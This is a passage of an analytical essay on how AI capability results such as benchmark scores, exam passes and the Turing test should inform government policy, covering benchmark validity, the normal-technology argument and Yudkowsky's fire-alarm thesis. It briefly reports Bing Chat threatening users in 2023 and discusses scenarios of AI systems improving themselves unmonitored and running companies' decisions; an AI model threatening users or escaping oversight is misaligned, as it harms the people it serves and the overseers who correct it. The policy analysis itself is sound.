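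OpenAI's other exam results allow a rough check of this sort. GPT-4 scored around the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the law school admission test, which fits the bar exam result reasonably well. But its writing scores were much lower than the bar exam headline alone would have suggested. It was at the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and somewhere between the 14th and 44th on an advanced high school exam in English language. In competitive programming, it was below the 5th percentile.

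For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences to see how common such problems are. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter drew at least some of their questions from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

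The review by Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that the press covers most. Two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately often. But the main finding, that almost every benchmark had at least one weakness, would probably still hold under a stricter review.

Poor validity can also make models look worse than they are. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so a model could lose the point for a correct answer in the wrong format. Akhtar and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, where OpenAI found that some automatic checks rejected working solutions. A government that ignored every flawed test would therefore miss some real advances.

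### Why high scores stop separating models

When models score near the top of a benchmark, chance and faulty questions account for more of the differences between their scores. If a model answers 95% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about one percentage point.

Suppose one model scores 96% and another 94%, each on its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error of the gap between them is about 1.4 points, so the two-point gap is not statistically significant by the usual test, which would require a gap of about 2.7 points.

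In practice, models usually answer the same questions, which can make the comparison more precise. The models in this example would miss 20 and 30 questions. If the weaker model missed the same 20 as the stronger one plus 10 others, the stronger model would be right on all ten questions where their results differed. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 500 tries. If the models had no misses in common, their results would differ on 50 questions, with the stronger model right on 30 and the weaker on 20. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The two-point gap is convincing in the first case but weak in the second, and readers can't tell which case applies from a news report that gives only the scores. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used statistical tests or gave any estimate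 of uncertainty.

Wrong answer keys also make large advances look small. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. If an improved model halves its true error rate from 4% to 2%, its score on the faulty test rises only from about 91.2% to 93.1%, so its apparent error rate falls from 8.8% to 6.9%. A model that scores above 95% on such a test must have matched some of the wrong keys, which is a reason to suspect contamination.

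MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of a model's general knowledge. GPT-3.5 scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer key or unclear wording. A perfect model that lost the point on every flawed question would score about 93.5%. Several models have now passed 90%, so scores have little room to rise. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, including leaked questions and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

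Models that score almost the same on a saturated test can be far apart on a harder one. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older test of materials research, but they were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder benchmark in the same field.

Developers responded by dropping the old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without published scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a popular set of maths problems. A company can have other reasons for leaving out a score, such as marketing, but the arithmetic above gives a legitimate reason to replace a saturated test, since it can no longer measure much improvement.

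### The harder tests

The best-known replacement is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in early 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that describes it, says it was created because models scored above 90% on MMLU. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer. This guaranteed low scores at launch. The scores showed that experts could still write questions that AI could not answer, but revealed little about how far AI had to go.

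Selecting questions this way also concentrates errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong answer keys, and models can answer 80% of the others. The filter removes 776 questions and leaves 194 sound ones. It also keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. About 13% of the final exam's answer keys would then be wrong, compared with 3% of those submitted. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. In their own review, the organisers put the disputed share at about 18%.

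Models have quickly come to score highly even on the harder tests. The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with unpublished maths problems that can take specialists hours or days. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most people, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. He reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

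Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that test how quickly a player can work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to two of Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of new models. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. As with GPT-4 and the bar exam, the result depended heavily on the test conditions, but even the lowest of these scores was more than 69 percentage points above the frontier models' scores in March.

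Some researchers have instead made tests of very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. Their average fell to 86% when the researchers required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

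Those two figures are compatible. A model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row, if its errors are independent. Most benchmarks report only accuracy on a single attempt, which shows whether a model can do a task. For a task such as reading a medical chart, it matters more whether the model gets it right every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from early 2026 had got wrong at least once in four tries, so their results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of vision, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and eight models all failed 16% of the 2,876 items on all three attempts.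 The same generation of models could solve research-level maths problems in late 2026, despite these errors in vision.

### The 2025 Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported GPT-4.5's pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 students and paid online workers took part. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was the person. If the system were indistinguishable from a human, judges would choose it half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people.

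That result depended on instructing the model to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 played without that character, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. The study also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time, slightly more often than they picked GPT-4o (21%), an OpenAI model that also played without a character.

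In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the researchers had set the bar too low, because fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is much easier than fooling "a trained judge for hours". He credited the philosopher Toby Ord with quickly spotting that the fine print made the result less convincing, and he also pointed to the coaching and the comparison with ELIZA. His main objection was that the test measures how gullible people are, so a better result would not have changed his mind.

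The objection about difficulty is weaker than it looks. Turing himself predicted in 1950 that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The judges who faced GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time. Turing also expected the machine to pretend, for example by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, so his rules allowed the coaching. The comparison with ELIZA applies to GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 beat ELIZA comfortably even without a character to play.

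The objection about gullibility is stronger, and ELIZA's score supports it, since a program that understands nothing convinced almost a quarter of the judges. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at an event in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and giving mostly canned and evasive replies. Its success led to no lasting progress in AI, as Marcus had predicted in the New Yorker at the time. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, whom Marcus quotes, had already written in 1995 that passing the test was "not a sensible goal" for the field.

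Scientific American explained the muted reaction in 2025 by saying that people had raised their standard for intelligence once machines began to meet it. That may be true of the public. But many specialists had stopped treating the Turing test as a serious measure decades before any machine passed it, so their lack of interest was consistent with what they had long said.

### Moving the goalposts

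The broader charge is that critics always change the standard after AI meets it, which people call moving the goalposts, or the AI effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that once machines can do a task, people downgrade it to a mechanical skill to keep humans special. He credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". A writer in Scientific American describes a friend who thinks that anyone from 1995 who saw today's systems would call them humanlike, and perhaps superhuman.

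Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a similar case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. They answered yes, by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. They pointed out that no person is perfect or can do everything, so it is unfair to demand either of a machine. They also argued that we should judge AI's intelligence as we judge other people's, by the range of things it can do. Critics can reply that this range is good evidence in people partly because human abilities tend to go together, and that the poor results in visual perception show a model's abilities may not.

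Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is near general ability. She believes that a system near general ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and that any other system would pass it only 5% of the time. Then a system passes. The new probability is

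(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%.

Now suppose a critic convinces her that the test was easier to pass without general ability than she had thought, and that the 5% should have been 60%. The calculation becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

She should probably call an urgent meeting if the first set of numbers is right, but she has learned very little if the second is. The system, the test and the result are the same in both cases, so the only disagreement is over how often a system without general ability would pass.

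Chess shows that such a revision can be justified. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it could do nothing except play chess. Its win was therefore evidence that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

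Revising the interpretation of a test result is an excuse when the only new information is that a machine has passed. Deep Blue's makers could explain how it won, and the corrected bar exam percentile came from a new analysis of who takes the exam in February, so both of those revisions had other grounds. Someone who decides that a test was too easy, but cannot explain how the system passed without the ability the test was meant to measure, is only rejecting the conclusion.

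If systems without general ability often pass a test, failing it is also weaker evidence that a system lacks general ability. A failure would have reduced the official's 10% estimate to about 1.2% with her original numbers, and to 2.7% with the critic's. So a critic who spent years citing AI's failures at a task as proof of its limits, then calls the task meaningless once AI succeeds, must also withdraw part of the earlier argument.

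Weak evidence from several passes also accumulates. On the critic's numbers, a pass multiplies the odds that AI is near general ability by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Seven independent passes would multiply them by about 17 and raise the probability from 10% to about 65%, nearly as high as a single pass raised it on the original numbers. Someone who dismisses each result separately and starts again from 10% every time would miss this increase. The calculation only holds if the passes are independent, and seven exams that all reward memorised text are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

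### What a critic has to predict

Critics can best show that they are not making excuses by saying in advance what a model will fail at and what result would change their minds. A critic who thinks an exam score came from contamination should predict a large drop on new questions of the same kind. A critic who thinks the bar exam has little to do with practising law should name a legal task, such as drafting a contract to a client's instructions, and predict how a model that passed the exam would score on it.

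In 2014 Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which an AI system would watch a television programme and answer questions about it. In his post about the 2025 Turing test, he offered to bet that no current system would come close to human performance on a careful version. That prediction could have been proved wrong, but he estimated that building the test would cost $25 million to $50 million, and by then nobody had built it.

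François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Someone who accepts this as the rule for when to stop raising the standard can replace one test with another several times without moving the goalposts, because the rule stays the same. The rule also gives a way to measure progress, since such tasks should become harder to find. Models scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-3 within months of its release, and the best models now answer nearly all of the questions in Humanity's First Exam on a single try, although the exam was compiled by looking for questions that models got wrong. By this measure the gap is closing quickly, with vision as the main exception.

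Since 2023, the objection that high scores hide unreliable performance has held up better than the objection that models mostly repeat answers from their training data. The second objection implied that models would do badly on unpublished problems, and the FrontierMath scores contradict that. Kelly and colleagues, however, still found failures on questions that most people can answer. They measured how often those failures happened, so anyone can check whether the next models fail less often.

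## The argument that no level of capability calls for action by itself

Governments can sensibly ignore a test score that reveals little about what a model can do. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and argue that policymakers would have nothing to act on even if a company built AGI and announced it truthfully. If they are right, many of the low grades on the response scale reflect sound judgement.

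Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event", for three main reasons. AI changes the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades. The danger from a system depends on what people let it do, and they can limit that however capable it becomes. AGI also has no clear boundary, so nobody could tell when a company had crossed it. The atomic bomb was different, because its explosion was unmistakable and its use changed world politics at once.

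This reasoning does not necessarily apply more strongly to lesser results, such as exam passes, because a narrow ability can be dangerous by itself. A model far from AGI might therefore still give officials a reason to act.

### How quickly AI spreads

Kapoor and Narayanan had set out their wider view a few weeks earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan's conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides the spread of AI into four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and organisations rebuild their work around them. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan uses it to explain why factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Owners who only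 replaced steam power with electricity gained little until they reorganised production around the assembly line.

Narayanan's team also found a good reason for companies to hold back. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could use it for those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which would make it almost useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

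The labour market has so far fitted the premise. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's dangers, observed in May 2026 that employment and wages were still rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, such as radiology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts the forecast for jobs in 2035 but says jobs are the wrong thing to ask about.

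*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) is a published conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra argued that the first dangerous use of AI needs only one fast adopter, even if cautious users such as hospitals and courts delay the point at which AI has changed every job. She thought the most likely fast adopters were the AI companies themselves, which might use AI mostly to speed up their own research and put little effort into products. People outside the companies would then see few effects until a far more capable system appeared, perhaps within a few years.

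Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. But he named two kinds of evidence that would change his mind. A general personal assistant that worked well enough to book flights and send emails in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift". Proof that AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money would be another. Outsiders cannot see the second kind of evidence unless companies disclose it, and Cotra and Narayanan both supported measures to make them do so.

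### AI that improves AI

Cotra's scenario is a version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this could speed up progress without limit, but they admit in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong and that the effects might be sudden. They therefore want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

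This concession weakens the paper's conclusion. A warning system is worth building only if somebody would act on the warning, so at least one kind of capability result does call for a response. The paper's point that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for still holds, because a system could match people at most tasks without being able to improve itself, or the reverse.

Evidence from 2026 makes the concession more important. Sarma and colleagues note that in February OpenAI called a new model its first to be "instrumental in creating itself". They suggest two results that should make planners abandon the assumption of slow progress: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

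In May, Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had reported no check for copied code. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help.

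Narayanan said in his July 2026 talk that he took recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. Even a superintelligent system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He also said that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. A program that tries many small design changes and keeps those that work has improved itself in a sense, but software has done that for years. Replacing the creativity of the world's AI researchers would be much harder, because AI is best at tasks whose results it can check, and nobody knows how to test for creativity.

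Part of this argument soon became outdated. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, and four months later Alpöge and Claude announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The distinction between checkable and uncheckable work has held up better, since a computer can check a proof. But much of AI research is checkable too, because a researcher can train a model and measure whether it has improved, so the distinction is less reassuring about AI companies than about most other workplaces.

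### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as the ability to solve given tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the surrounding world. They say Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conflated the two in his description of "powerful AI". A system needs only capability to prove an unsolved theorem, but it also needs people to give it access if it is to order materials or direct experiments. On this view, a financial regulator should care less about a model's maths score than about whether the model can move money without approval.

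Competition may make it hard to withhold that access. Cotra described companies whose human chief executives keep the title but let AI make every decision, because all their rivals do the same. Narayanan agreed that businesses were heading towards that kind of dependence, though over decades, and compared doing without AI to running a company today without the internet. If he is right about the speed, governments have time to set limits. The second premise therefore depends on the first, and it offers little protection if adoption is fast.

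Misuse is a bigger problem for the argument, because criminals will give a model as much access as they can. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their reply to Thompson, that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Thompson thinks such dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that rivals can match the leading models within months, so restrictions would delay misuse only briefly and would have to become steadily harsher to work.

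Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source. For example, governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing at hospitals and power grids, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. Software that finds security flaws on a superhuman scale has been freely available for years, and defenders use it as one of their main tools. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

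Resilience is still a response to capability, however, and defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a possible example from around the start of December 2026, when three American security bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz connected the news to AI but said the situation was not yet clear. If an AI result did prompt the warning, officials treated a capability as reason enough for urgent defensive work, although a public statement scores only 1 on the response scale.

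Cotra also asked Narayanan about a more extreme case, in which a controlled trial found that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather control the materials than pause AI development. But he "could see some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was strong enough and pausing would actually keep the ability from attackers. So even a leading defender of the normal-technology view accepts that a test result could, in some circumstances, justify a pause.

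### Whether anyone could see the line

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nobody will know when AGI has arrived. They sort definitions of AGI into three types and find a flaw in each.

Whether a system meets a definition of AGI based on impact, such as OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", depends as much on the world as on the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Nobody could confirm that AI met such a definition until AI had spread through the economy, and by then it would be too late for the milestone to serve as a warning.

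Definitions based on a system's internals depend on whether it truly understands, plans and learns as people do. Researchers cannot observe these qualities directly, so they use substitutes such as the Turing test. Developers then find ways to pass these tests with systems that lack the qualities. AI could also transform society long before it resembled a human mind in every respect.

Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores. For example, one question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines human-machine parity by performance on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Such targets encourage developers to build systems that score well on the test but may not be useful elsewhere.

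These are good reasons not to write "AGI" into a law, but they don't show that every threshold is useless. A legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol works even though nothing special happens at exactly that level. An official can also test for a particular ability, as in Cotra's smallpox trial, without deciding whether the system is generally intelligent.

The lack of a clear line may even be a reason to act sooner. Yudkowsky also expected no clear signal of AGI and concluded that people should prepare without waiting for one. He disagrees with "AI as Normal Technology" mainly about how fast AI's effects will arrive. If they take decades, governments can watch them develop and adjust, but if they take two years, a government that waits for proof will probably act too late.

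Kapoor and Narayanan apply their rule consistently. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was strange for one product to change anyone's view of where AI was heading.

### How much evidence should come first

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper led by Rishi Bommasani with Narayanan among its seventeen authors, argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. It called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it, and for a plan that matches policy responses to different conditions in society.

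There are good arguments for this caution. Sarma and colleagues list several harms of acting too early, including paperwork that large companies can handle and start-ups cannot, limits on AI tools that defenders need, and research that never happens. Nobody can count abandoned projects, so officials may underestimate the damage. Narayanan told Cotra that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom over speculative risks. He wanted supporters of intervention to name a real-world measure that would show the danger growing.

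Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. A record of safe operation can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

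Casper and colleagues also compare demands for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' past efforts to delay regulation. They note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the article did not list. The article should have listed them, but they do not make the argument wrong. The comparison with those industries does not make it wrong either, because people can misuse a sound principle.

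Their reply is more useful where it distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. On the response scale, process rules are mostly a 3 and substantive limits a 4.

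For example, suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that the next generation of models will cause $100 billion of harm. A limit on release would prevent the harm but cost $10 billion. Its expected benefit is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, so it is not worth imposing. Now suppose mandatory tests costing $100 million would reveal whether the danger was real. The government would then impose the limit only if it was needed, saving a net $90 billion in that case. The expected gain is 5% of $90 billion, or $4.5 billion, which is 45 times the cost of the tests.

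Even if the tests caught only half of real dangers, the expected gain would be $2.25 billion. The duty would pay for itself unless the tests were nearly useless, compliance cost far more than expected, or the government did not act on a bad result.

This makes the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe less severe, because a government can require information early and save strict limits for later. California eventually did roughly this. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The rules in SB 53, which he signed a year later, resemble several of the fifteen evidence-producing measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. By their count, the European Union had adopted nine of the fifteen as of February 2025, while Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

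### Matching policies to evidence

Governments still have to decide which evidence should change which policies. Sarma and colleagues match policies to their three stages of capability, deployment and effects on society. Workforce measures can usually wait until effects on society appear, but security measures cannot, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it is deployed. Governments therefore need access to models before release, and should assess whether practical obstacles would still stop an attacker. They should continue to support research regardless of the latest results.

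For example, suppose a general-purpose model answers 95% of the questions on a country's medical licensing exam correctly, more than almost any human candidate.

| Evidence | What officials learn | Policies to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the exam | It can answer written medical questions | Fund independent tests on real cases and find out who already uses the model |
| Hospitals or many patients use it | Its mistakes can now hurt people | Set rules on approval, supervision, liability and incident reports |
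| Doctors' workloads, vacancies or pay change | The health system needs different staff | Adjust training places, retraining and budgets |

A medical exam result alone should not give the model a licence to practise. Licensing bodies give the exam to people who have also trained with patients. The score also does not show whether the model's errors are predictable, and if they are random, a doctor has to check everything it produces.

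The result should not trigger biosecurity rules either, because the exam does not test whether a model can help make a weapon. The government should test for that separately, whether or not the model passes the exam.

The stages can overlap. A general-purpose chatbot may already have millions of users when someone gives it the exam, so patients may be relying on it for advice long before any hospital adopts it. In that case, the health ministry should start with the second row of the table.

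Training places are a problem for the opposite reason. Doctors take a decade or more to train, so a ministry that waits for vacancies to fall will keep admitting students for jobs that may no longer exist. Cutting places because of one exam would be worse, since a shortage of doctors would also last a decade or more. The ministry should make student numbers easier to adjust and review them regularly. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments have to build unemployment insurance and retraining programs before workers need them.

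Sarma and colleagues also advise that certain indicator results should trigger a reassessment rather than set off policies automatically. That is a reasonable middle position, since a milestone can require officials to reassess a policy without determining what they should do.

### How much inaction the argument justifies

The normal-technology argument justifies leaving employment law, school curriculums and professional licensing alone when a model passes an exam or a company announces AGI. Labour market evidence up to mid-2026 supports waiting. The argument does not justify ignoring evidence that AI could help attackers or speed up its own development, because slow adoption does not protect against either. Nor is it a reason to delay measurement and disclosure, which are needed to tell whether its premises still hold.

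Kapoor and Narayanan agree with much of this. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports transparency rules, independent audits and measures to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the US government had taken no concrete action on transparency or auditing, although both sides of the debate wanted it. However, a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, took their argument to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature.

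The argument may or may not have caused governments to do so little. The essays of 2025 cannot explain what governments did after AlphaGo, ChatGPT or GPT-4, which all came earlier. The demand for evidence is older, and Newsom publicly cited it when he vetoed a binding limit, though he gave other reasons too. Governments seldom explain why they did nothing, so when a result gets a 0, officials may have judged it uninformative or never considered it.

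## Why a public result does not produce agreement to act

Officials may also take a result seriously but do nothing because nobody around them seems alarmed. Yudkowsky's 2017 argument that AGI would have no fire alarm starts from this possibility and a psychology experiment on how people behave in a room filling with smoke.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes they began releasing white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors told to show no concern.

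Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the two actors. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance of at least one report in a group would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

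Part of the difference was that people in groups noticed the smoke later. According to a textbook account by Lumen Learning, people working alone noticed it in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20 seconds. But a 15-second delay does not explain why people who had noticed the smoke stayed in their seats for minutes.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is privately worried but tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong.

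A fire alarm gets people out of the building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. This common knowledge means that nobody looks foolish for standing up. Most alarms are false and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He thought that people who hesitate at the sight of smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure what the others will think of them.

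He suggested a way to check for the same mistake in thinking about AI. Suppose a minister believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, but feels too uncertain to support a new safety law. She then imagines that all her colleagues give the same odds and agree that those odds justify the law. If her doubts disappear, she was uncertain about her colleagues' views rather than about when AGI will arrive.

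### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky also argues that no AI result could serve as the alarm. One reason is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People with only average knowledge of a field are less likely to see a breakthrough coming.

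Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the well-known AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which systems were then scoring between 50% and 60%. Within months a system had reached about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future was not based on a worked-out forecast.

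A forecast can be sound and still give no warning that a breakthrough is close. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. If breakthroughs arrive in a similar way, good forecasters could keep predicting the same wait right up to the breakthrough.

Yudkowsky's second reason is that people can always explain away an impressive result, and sometimes they are right. Nobody knows in advance which tasks require general intelligence, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He accepted that Deep Blue's win was an example. He thought AlphaGo was a more serious sign because its methods were more general, but anyone could still argue publicly that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

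Yudkowsky's third reason is that the signs researchers said would convince them AGI was close would appear only when it was almost finished or already here. Some said they would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, others when their work stopped feeling difficult, and others when an AI seemed intelligent in conversation. He predicted that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots have since made that example obsolete, and sceptics now use others.

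### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, replied in her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepted that groups often respond too weakly to danger, but doubted that fear of embarrassment was the main cause or that real fire alarms work mainly by removing it. She also argued that people deal with many risks that have no alarm, as evidence and discussion gradually change what it is normal to worry about. She therefore saw no reason to expect inaction just because there is no single decisive signal.

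The smoke experiment directly supports the premise that groups respond less than individuals, but the premise about embarrassment is weaker. A student who sees two calm people may be afraid of looking silly, or may reasonably conclude that the others know something about the smoke. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, which have different remedies. If officials are embarrassed, a confidential survey that reveals their colleagues' worries might be enough to free them to act, but if they are taking one another's calm as evidence, they also need independent evidence about the danger.

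Grace is also right that alarms do more than one thing. Most people have practised leaving a building since childhood, so when a bell rings they know where to go and whom to follow. There has been no such drill for AI, so even if a result convinced every minister of the danger, they would still have to argue about what to do.

Yudkowsky's prediction that no sign would be beyond dispute has held so far. But the EU, California and New York had all adopted binding duties for AI developers by the end of 2025 without waiting for such a sign. Their action supports Grace, although none of those laws goes nearly as far as Yudkowsky thinks necessary.

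### How a small difference can decide the outcome

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a model of collective behaviour to show why a group's response can be hard to predict. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

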